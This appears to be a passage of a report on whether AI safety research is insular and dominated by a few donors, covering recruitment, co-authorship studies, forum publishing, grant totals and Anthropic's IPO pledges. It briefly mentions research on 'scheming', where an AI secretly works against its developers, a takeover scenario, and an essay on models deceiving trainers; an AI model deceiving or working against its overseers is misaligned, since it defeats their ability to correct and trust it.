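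Academics also often marry one another, and universities call the difficulty of finding jobs for both partners in one place the "two-body problem", but a professor's spouse does not usually work for the company whose product the professor is testing. Living with colleagues also makes it riskier to complain about them, and residents of some shared houses have made serious allegations of abuse.

### From first post to first job

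Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the field recruits and keeps its members. Their 2024 article in the journal *First Monday* opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time on safety papers from the forums. Members' accounts describe the steps in between.

A newcomer probably starts in a reading group. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* describes the purpose of such groups in general terms, as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety "as an intellectual community". Organisers want recruits who can reason about the subject, but *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post by a community member, warns that newcomers may skim the readings, or notice that they are confused, and still leave convinced of the conclusions.

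In February 2023, a visitor came to Berkeley to ask about social pressure. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked more casually with about 30, and turned the experiences of about ten of them into short vignettes, using pseudonyms taken mostly from Shakespeare. One of them, "Aaron", had run a local effective altruism group. He said the discussion templates from the Centre for Effective Altruism came with the conclusions already filled in, and he took this as a hint to hold conversations that seemed open but make sure they reached those conclusions. By the time the vignettes came out, he no longer endorsed this account.

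Next the student has to show what she can do, and the easiest way is to write. Moderators check a new user's first contribution to LessWrong, and after that a senior researcher may read it and reply the same day. She also has to learn the house style. "Adrian", who is also in the vignettes, develops his ideas through metaphor and free association, then rewrites them with citations and tidy arguments because he expects rationalists to dismiss the original.

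A newcomer can turn for career advice to 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board and ranks power-seeking AI systems first among problems to work on. She may apply for a training fellowship such as MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced mentors and has an admission rate nearly as low as Harvard's. If she gets in, her mentor can introduce her to other researchers and write a reference when she applies for a grant to continue on her own.

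Meeting people matters a lot at this stage. "Valentine" ran into an established professional in Berkeley by chance, made a good impression and was invited to an after-hours office party, a kind of event he hadn't known existed. Several well-known alignment researchers were there, and the conversations helped him with his own work. He compared the experience to a computer game in which talking to one character opens up a new part of the map.

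Knowing people also helps with the last step, getting a job. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet an unknown applicant, who is "literally a random person from the internet", but can simply message someone he knows.

This route is much more open at the start than an academic career, and someone without a degree or a famous university can go far on it. It becomes harder later, when acquaintances and references matter more. By that stage, examiners and anonymous referees, some of them unsympathetic, would have read a doctoral student's work. The student in this example may get a paid research job without ever having to persuade anyone who doubts the premises.

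### One community, and how much it disagrees

Ahmed and colleagues studied how AI safety became an epistemic community and what holds it together. They began in 2022 by examining who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, which was funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was then a cryptocurrency billionaire. They traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and examined four sites where members recruit people and produce knowledge. A talk notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, mentions a companion study of how alignment researchers work.

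Web forums and career advising make up the first site. Members post research without formal review, and others build on it within days because they think the matter is urgent. Career advisers direct readers to jobs, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and in the British government. The second site is forecasting, where members estimate when machines will match people and how likely a catastrophe is. Ahmed told Overthink that the community has also created its own polling organisations, whose figures reach journalists and officials.

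The third site is safety research, and the fourth is prize competitions, in which a sponsor pays for the best answers to a question. One recent contest on using AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge had a budget of about $200,000. Most prizes were between $5,000 and $50,000, and winners could be offered further paid work. A contest like this can attract people who have never posted on a forum, but the sponsor still chooses what they should work on.

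Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one, and that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that human-level AI is only a few years away could make the community's career advice more pressing. People who follow that advice could then produce research and forecasts that the next newcomers read.

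This description is convincing, but the study's design limits what it can show about insularity. The researchers started with grantees of a single effective altruist fund, who were likely to share ideas and acquaintances, and this made them more likely to find one community. They also chose not to examine parallel groups such as AI ethics in depth. Economists and physicists have their own reading lists, forums and prizes too, so without a comparison it is hard to tell which of these habits are peculiar to AI safety. Ahmed is a critic of the field, though she told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were "very earnest" and that some were neither effective altruists nor longtermists.

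The abstract and introduction drew three comments when someone posted them on LessWrong. One reader complained that the text came in large blocks and that its main point was hard to find. The poster explained that the paper was not their own, and the third comment was a suggestion for formatting abstracts better. Nobody said whether the argument was right. Three comments are too few to prove much, but a community that prides itself on seeking criticism could have done better.

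Interviews with people inside the field show more varied views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports conversations with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer found more disagreement than expected. Seven of the experts thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, while two explicitly rejected it. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause.

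Many of them also agreed with the critics. Eight said the field was too insular. Of these, two complained that colleagues dismissed AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, two thought computer scientists undervalued other disciplines, and two said jargon such as "p(doom)" put outsiders off. The activist Holly Elmore suspected that some rationalists deliberately kept others out because they wanted to work only with people who shared their views. Nine of the 17 objected to the field's reliance on abstract argument, and four thought members deferred too much to a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

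The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so the eight complaints about insularity do not mean that the other nine people disagreed. The interviewer also picked people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would make the field look more divided than it is. But everyone in the sample took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. Because the sample included nobody who rejected the framework, the interviews cannot be used to answer Rao's complaint that members argue freely inside a framework they find hard to question.

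The Berkeley vignettes suggest that junior people find it harder to speak up. "Hamlet", a young safety researcher, avoids asking stupid questions because he came to Berkeley to find mentors and fears they will ignore him. "William" rejects the transhumanist future the people around him seem to want, but he says little about it, partly because he does not want to distract them from more urgent dangers. "Fang" would like to ask whether effective altruism is bad and whether alignment work has done more harm than good. Most of his friends and colleagues belong to the movement, and he fears what would happen to those friendships if he left.

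These are a handful of stories, and the visitor prompted them with questions such as which topics were hard to think about because of social pressure. By the time of publication, some of the people felt less strongly about what they had said, and others felt more strongly. "Romeo", a recent graduate, had no complaints and was delighted to have found people who cared whether humanity survived. Still, the vignettes fit well with the expert interviews. A newcomer who needs a mentor, a grant and somewhere to live has more reason to keep quiet than a well-known researcher, who can call the field insular under her own name and keep her job. The newcomer's silence may leave senior people thinking that everyone agrees with them.

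### Who writes papers with whom

Publication records can show how often safety researchers work with outsiders, which interviews cannot. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove papers about other subjects, which left 6,442. They classed authors as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in their papers, then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left a network of 4,564 people.

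Their main measure is *homophily*, the share of links in a network that join people of the same kind. Here a link means that two people have written a paper together. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat work on safety and each has written with the other two, which makes three links. Dan, Eve and Fay work on ethics. Dan has written with Eve, and Eve with Fay, which makes two more. Cat and Dan have also written together, which makes the only link between the fields.

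Five of the six links stay within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. Four links involve a safety researcher, and three of those stay within safety (75%). Three involve an ethics researcher, and two of those stay within ethics (67%). Both figures are lower than 83% because the link between Cat and Dan counts against each field, but only once in the whole network.

Roytburg and Miller found almost the same numbers in the real network: 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one field overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half of these links would stay within one, so the preference is strong. Ethics researchers show it to nearly the same degree as safety researchers. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers by their shared authors instead, ethics was more closed than safety, at 61.6% against 46.5%. These figures give little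 support to critics who treat insularity as peculiar to AI safety.

The 83.1% also describes only part of the network. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every link to a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the people in the network. If the example also included Gus, who writes about both subjects and has published with all six of the others, homophily would still be 83% under that calculation, even though anyone could now reach anyone else through Gus.

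The study's best-known finding is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but its detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The shortest chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher passes through one of the best-connected 5% of authors in 88.1% of cases. The figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so it does not show that the connection between the fields is particularly fragile. A few people with a great many co-authors hold the whole network together, however it is divided.

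The distances between researchers are also smaller than talk of a schism suggests. A chain of five links or fewer connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect by chance. Such chains connect only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

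Another difficulty is that the safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "validation", and the ethics keywords include "copyright" and "data privacy". The safety group may therefore include many engineers with no connection to effective altruism. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simpler definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They find it appealing but in tension with how people in the field talk. Under this definition, most of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers would have counted as safety papers, and there would have been no divide to measure.

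The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where many of the people critics have in mind publish. This is its most serious gap for testing the insularity claim. Safety researchers who present at large conferences have already made some effort to engage with other researchers, so the study probably misses the most insular part of the field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a sample closer to that group. They compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model rated how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. On both scales, 95.4% of the papers scored low. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but low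 scores don't show intent, since a paper on making a classifier robust to noise, for example, has no particular reason to discuss justice.

About 75% of ethics papers never mention safety, whereas 60% of safety papers never mention ethics. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to reject the other field's approach outright (1.48% against 0.34%), and safety papers were more likely to build on both (2.14% against 1.19%). These last percentages are small, and the ratings are rough. The researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgements. Even so, the results do not suggest that safety researchers ignore ethics more than ethics researchers ignore safety.

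Some of the distance between safety and ethics researchers probably comes from their training. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from the two fields and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference that tries to bring the fields together. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less than the others did, and they worked across disciplines less often. A preference for benchmarks over interviews might well keep engineers and sociologists apart, regardless of their views on extinction.

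### Publishing on forums instead of in journals

Safety researchers used the forums partly because they had few other venues. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that the field had workshops at the large AI conferences but no independent conference, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

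The other reason is speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. A researcher who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to wait that long for referees. On a forum, an author can publish today, get detailed objections tomorrow and correct any mistakes in public. Readers can also see the objections, whereas most journals keep referees' reports private.

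Peer review also works poorly in computer science. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have used ChatGPT to write their reviews that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. Most machine-learning researchers now post their papers before peer review. AI safety's reliance on unreviewed work is therefore less unusual than it would be in medicine, where refereeing is more careful.

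Krueger has nevertheless argued on LessWrong that his colleagues should publish in the ordinary way. He listed the reasons they give for not doing so: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they do not know how to write machine-learning papers, they are too busy, and nobody wants to. The first reason suggests that the group is insular, which is also the main weakness of forum comments as a check. There may be dozens of comments, and they may be harsh, but most come from people who have read the same books and accept the same premises.

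Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, became fashionable in AI safety and attracted many trainees. Specialists in language processing complained to one another that the newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods. A referee from that field might have caught some of the reinvention early.

Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They argued that in both cases a small, close-knit group of scientists hoped or feared to find something and were too ready to see it. Transformer quotes their warning that most papers on such behaviour come from "a small set of overlapping authors". These critics take the danger seriously themselves, so their criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility.

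Some work gets even less scrutiny than a forum post. Ajeya Cotra, one of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought that MIRI and others had been too secretive about their results. They feared helping companies build more capable systems, but secrecy also kept away people who might have found mistakes. Frontier labs have a different problem. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research papers before release, and mostly commented on how the papers would be perceived.

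*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes stricter standards for the field than those of ordinary machine learning. Navaie argues that safety researchers have to show that something terrible will not happen, which takes more evidence than showing that a system can do a task. Under the paper's eight principles, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data unless the information was dangerous, report failures and keep a running list of what they did not know. For any major safety claim, they would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result.

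In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers against some of these standards. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but only one was open enough about its materials, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample was very small, and Navaie scored it alone. The last standard is also hard to meet, since nobody could attempt a replication until the paper came out. But the result suggests that moving from forums to conferences would not be enough, because referees judge whether a paper is plausible and rarely rerun the experiment.

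Replication by a team that did not share the first team's friends and funders would answer the insularity claim better than forum comments or peer review. But it would take months, and researchers turned to the forums because they thought they could not wait that long.

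## Who pays: grant and company records

The claim about funding is easier to check than the claim about insularity, because American charities file public tax returns and most large donors to AI safety publish at least some of their grants. These records show fairly clearly how few people supply the money, but they provide much less evidence about whether those people influence what researchers conclude.

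### The donors up to 2022

In its early years MIRI depended heavily on donors who had made their money in technology. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave about $1.6 million in total. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, became a donor to MIRI and an early investor in DeepMind. He doubted that AI was an existential threat until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours at an airport restaurant in San Francisco, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Fortune (2020) cited an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019.

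University researchers first received large sums in 2015. Soon after the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded with Max Tegmark. The institute ran an open competition, received about 300 applications and divided roughly $7 million among 37 teams. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. Many of the winners already had academic careers and could have returned to their old subjects when the money ran out, so they depended on these donors much less than MIRI's staff did.

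Open Philanthropy soon became the main funder. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple still supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. The organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to the Longterm Wiki, which cites an overview on LessWrong.

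AI safety then received two cryptocurrency fortunes within a year of each other. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu tokens, a currency that had begun as a joke. The gift was worth about $665 million, more than everyone else had given to AI safety up to then. But the institute has passed on little of this to other researchers. Its 2025 grants totaled $7.08 million, divided among eight recipients.

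The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried funded it, and it planned to give away as much as $1 billion that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI and several other causes. FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned, and grantees who had relied on its promises to hire people had to look for money elsewhere. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. The bankruptcy estate tried to recover grants that had already been paid. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

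Effective altruists say they learned from this not to rely on any one funder, but most of those in AI safety still do. The head of an animal-welfare charity described the lesson to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

### The largest donor's share

The best recent totals are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that itself makes grants. It gives 2025 figures for eight of the donors it covers, which add up to $566 million. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72% of that. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, gave $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn set up in 2019, gave $35 million, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gave $30 million. The four smaller funders gave about $32 million between them.

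Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. The index is 1 for a single donor and 0.1 for ten equal donors. Coefficient's 72% share contributes 0.52, Longview's 10.6% adds 0.011, and the other six together add 0.008. The total is 0.54, slightly above the 0.5 for two equal donors. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index passes 0.18.

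These figures leave out governments and the frontier labs, which fund their own safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute costs somewhat less than $100 million a year. The labs don't publish comparable accounts, so any figure for them is a guess. The table shows what happens if one government spends $100 million and three labs spend either $50 million or $200 million each. Its last row uses Manifund's estimates for 2026 and again leaves out governments and labs.

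| What is counted | Total | Coefficient's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors, 2025 | $566 million | 72% | 0.54 |
| Donors, one government, three labs at $50 million | $816 million | 50% | 0.29 |
| Donors, one government, three labs at $200 million | $1,266 million | 32% | 0.19 |
| Donors, expected for 2026 | $1,852 million | 54% | 0.33 |

A critic and a defender of the field could each truthfully cite a different row, and which one is relevant depends on whose choices are in question. An engineer at Google DeepMind is paid by Google and needn't care what Moskovitz thinks. A nonprofit that wants to test Google's models without taking Google's money looks to the donors in the first row, where one organisation has nearly three-quarters of the money. Counting the labs makes the field look less dependent on philanthropists and more dependent on the companies it is supposed to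 check.

The donor figures are rough too. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and its $1 billion for 2026 also covers risks other than AI. But its public database leaves out some very large grants, such as $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026. Some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. For example, BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and makes small grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. Totals by organisation also don't show how much each person gave. Moskovitz personally supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026.

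Total funding more than triples between 2025 and 2026, and Coefficient's share falls even though its giving more than doubles. Some of the new funders are independent of the older donors. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees.

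Other funders come from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, said in June that it was completing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", and Manifund expects it to give $250 million this year. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has promised British safety researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years.

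Governments also fund this work, sometimes with backing from AI companies. The UK institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The American government offers university researchers awards of about $1.5 million each through AI Forge, a programme run by its defence research agency and the National Science Foundation.

### How a donor decides

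Open Philanthropy documented its first large grant to MIRI, in 2016, unusually well. Its staff asked outside academics and their own technical advisers to review MIRI's papers, and the reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy published these doubts but still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because so few people were working on the problem. A year later, after one outside expert had written a very favourable review, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One enthusiastic reviewer could therefore outweigh several sceptical ones. An academic funding panel would probably have rejected MIRI both times.

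Coefficient has 43 people on teams that make AI grants. They mostly look for projects themselves instead of waiting for applications, though some programmes are open to anyone. In September 2026 Coefficient invited founders to start new safety organisations and published a list of the ones it wanted. It offered between $200,000 and more than $200 million, depending on the project's stage. It filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

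Tallinn's fund spreads the judgement among more people. Applicants usually start with a small, fast grant from one of about 40 "speculators", each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. This guarantees them a place in the main round, where a dozen part-time recommenders rate how much good each extra dollar given to a project would do. Software turns the ratings into a proposed budget. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to allocate and thinks a small institute needs $200,000 for an essential hire but would waste anything more, while a second project could make moderately good use of any amount. The software would give the institute $200,000 and the second project $100,000. The donors then decide how much weight each recommender gets.

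They have a lot of discretion at that last stage. In 2026 the fund expected to give $2 million to $4 million through its "Freedom" track, but it recommended $31 million. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty", and that some applications had not gone forward even though evaluators had recommended them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong's parent organisation, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses a similar process and expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its 15 evaluators include Habryka, Yudkowsky, MIRI's president Nate Soares and Scott Alexander. They disagree with one another about a good deal, but a researcher who thinks Yudkowsky's whole approach was a mistake would still be asking a panel that includes him to fund work arguing that.

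At the opposite extreme, newcomers can get grants from BlueDot without knowing anyone famous. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, and applicants for its smallest grants wait five days on average.

### Could the money bend the research?

Donors influence a field most easily by choosing topics. According to a LessWrong analysis cited by the Longterm Wiki, 68% of $28 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety research in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do. There may have been good reasons for this, since governments were setting up testing institutes and companies had promised to hold back dangerous models without knowing how to recognise them. But the funding also gave graduate students a reason to choose evaluations over less fashionable subjects, because they could expect more jobs there.

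Self-censorship is harder to detect because it leaves no record. How a donor treats people whose statements it objects to gives some indication of how much reason grantees have to keep quiet. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant from a researcher over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The withdrawal had nothing to do with a scientific result. The company that runs the fund's grant process has also said it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Most charities would defend a rule of this kind, but it might lead an activist planning a loud campaign against the labs to tone it down.

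In a larger case, Good Ventures stopped supporting several kinds of work in 2024, including much of the rationalists' community building. Moskovitz mentioned the risk to his reputation and the limits on his time. LessWrong's parent organisation lost its largest source of funds and had to appeal to readers. This is the best evidence that falling out of favour with the main donor can be expensive, though it also suggests that a grantee can survive it. Readers and Tallinn made up much of the difference, and by 2026 Moskovitz was planning to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

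Some funders and grantees also had personal ties. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that he lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosure lets outsiders take such ties into account when they judge a decision, but a recusal rule would have someone else make it. In a field where the same few people were donors, advisers and housemates, there may have been nobody suitable to do that.

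There is no public case in which Coefficient, Tallinn or another large philanthropic donor told AI safety researchers to alter or bury a finding. The closest case involves a company, OpenAI, which paid the research group Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch's contract prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced an impressive score on the test in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch apologised for not being more open. The arrangement does not prove that the score was wrong, but it let a funder control what readers knew about a test of its own product.

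Open Philanthropy has also paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it held an essay contest on AI risk with $225,000 in prizes. One of the two first prizes went to economists who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. A second-place prize went to an essay that put the chance of models deceiving their trainers by default below 1%. A donor that punished dissent in any simple way would not do this, but the contest doesn't show how dissenters fare when they seek salaries. To test that, researchers could compare how many critics and supporters of the main arguments apply for grants, how many succeed and how their careers go afterwards, but donors seldom publish their rejections.

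### Money in Washington

The charge that donors buy policy became prominent in October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal departments and paid their salaries largely with money from Open Philanthropy. Critics told Bordelon that the fellows could lead lawmakers to focus on speculative catastrophes instead of present harms, and to support licensing rules that would protect the biggest companies. Two months later he reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

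Horizon and Open Philanthropy answered that Horizon chose its fellows independently and did not tell them which policies to support. RAND said its internal reviews protected its research from funders' influence. Outside money for congressional fellows was not new. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such placements for half a century, and Politico reported that December that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for the association's AI fellows in the Senate.

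The replies make the practice look ordinary, but it could still be harmful. Congress pays its staff badly and has few experts on AI, so offices listen to whoever sends them an expert for free. The reporting did not establish that any fellow had changed a bill. To find out, someone would have to compare the offices that took fellows with similar offices that didn't, before and after the fellows arrived.

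Opponents of stricter AI rules have since spent more openly. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. It wants a single set of light national rules to replace state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill. It reported raising about $125 million by the end of 2025, equal to nearly a third of what Coefficient gave to AI safety that year. Meta put $65 million into its own political committees.

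Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The gift is hard to classify for the funding claim because it helped the cause that effective altruist donors support, but came from an AI company whose rivals say that regulation suits it.

### Who owned Anthropic

Several of the field's main donors were also Anthropic's first investors. Seven people left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026) says Amodei had met Tallinn through MIRI and asked him for money early that year. Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million, according to the EA Forum's entry on the company. The other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research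 and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Bankman-Fried led the next round, which raised $580 million. FTX's estate sold his company's stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

About 85% of the money that donors spent on AI safety in 2025, $484 million of $566 million, came from four organisations that had invested in Anthropic's first round or whose main donors had done so. They are Coefficient, which gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn set up; Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt and his wife finance; and Macroscopic, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research. This overlap between donors and investors is much larger than the phrase "close to industry" suggests, though some of the investors may since have sold their shares or given them away.

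These investors mattered most at the beginning. By the time the company went public, ordinary venture capital firms held far larger stakes. Menlo and Lightspeed each had about $25 billion (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

### What the founders have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company had sold them to investors at $83 each. The prospectus lists how many shares each of the seven co-founders owns. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. They range from 232 million shares for Sam McCandlish to 244 million for Tom Brown and total 1.69 billion, or about a tenth of the company.

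The founders have pledged 80% of this, or 1.35 billion shares, to philanthropy. At $83 a share, the pledge is worth $112 billion. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which would make the pledge worth $131 billion. About 1% of the shares counted are options that the founders would have to pay to exercise. For comparison, Coefficient has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

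It is uncertain how much of the pledged money will reach recipients. The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with no fixed dates or recipients (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his holding, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. He cannot take those shares back.

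Anthropic itself has made a firmer commitment. It has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total and worth $70 billion at the offer price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund may support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, including workers affected by AI. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of stock with shares. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that matching could add $53 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

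Only part of this money will go to AI safety. According to Pollard's article, charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive some, and one co-founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children. But even a small part would change the field. If the founders kept their pledge and gave a tenth of the money to AI safety over ten years, they would spend $1.1 billion a year at the offer price, more than Coefficient expects to spend on all catastrophic risks in 2026. The complaint that a Facebook billionaire pays for AI safety would then be out of date, because the largest donors would be people who had made their fortunes by building AI systems.

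### The conflict of interest

Torres predicted in September that the flotation would send "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, says that Good Ventures owns Anthropic stock that was worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that this stock makes up most of its portfolio. Good Ventures finances much of the AI safety field, including, according to Bass, groups that fund the model-testing nonprofit METR. Bass concludes that METR would lose money if it harmed Anthropic, and so can't judge the company independently.

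The figures are Bass's own, and some of the argument overreaches. Bass writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but a grant from a foundation that owns shares in a company is not a salary from the company. An unfavorable report would reduce METR's funding only if it lowered Anthropic's share price, the fall shrank a foundation's budget, and the cut reached METR in particular. It is hard to imagine a researcher adjusting a test result with all that in mind. More plausibly, donors who own shares in one lab may come to think of it as the good one and prefer grantees who agree.

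Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, according to a New York Times report quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz, who had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, told the Times that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether a higher share price means more money for the couple's AI grants, which is the point Bass raised.

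Coefficient has adopted a much stronger rule than disclosure for its newer investments. In October 2026 it announced that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. If one of those companies does well, the gains pay for more mosquito nets, and Coefficient's AI staff get nothing extra. The separation isn't perfect, because Coefficient also supports work on malaria and could in principle move that money elsewhere as the Against Malaria Foundation grew richer.

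The founders' pledges are a weaker safeguard than they look. Someone who will give away 80% of a fortune has less reason to want money for luxuries but still has a strong reason to want a high share price, because each extra dollar pays for more of the good they hope to do. An effective altruist might feel this more strongly than an ordinary shareholder. The founders can also keep their pledges without losing control. They hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each can give away 98% of the Class A stock they held at the flotation and still have a say in how the special share votes.

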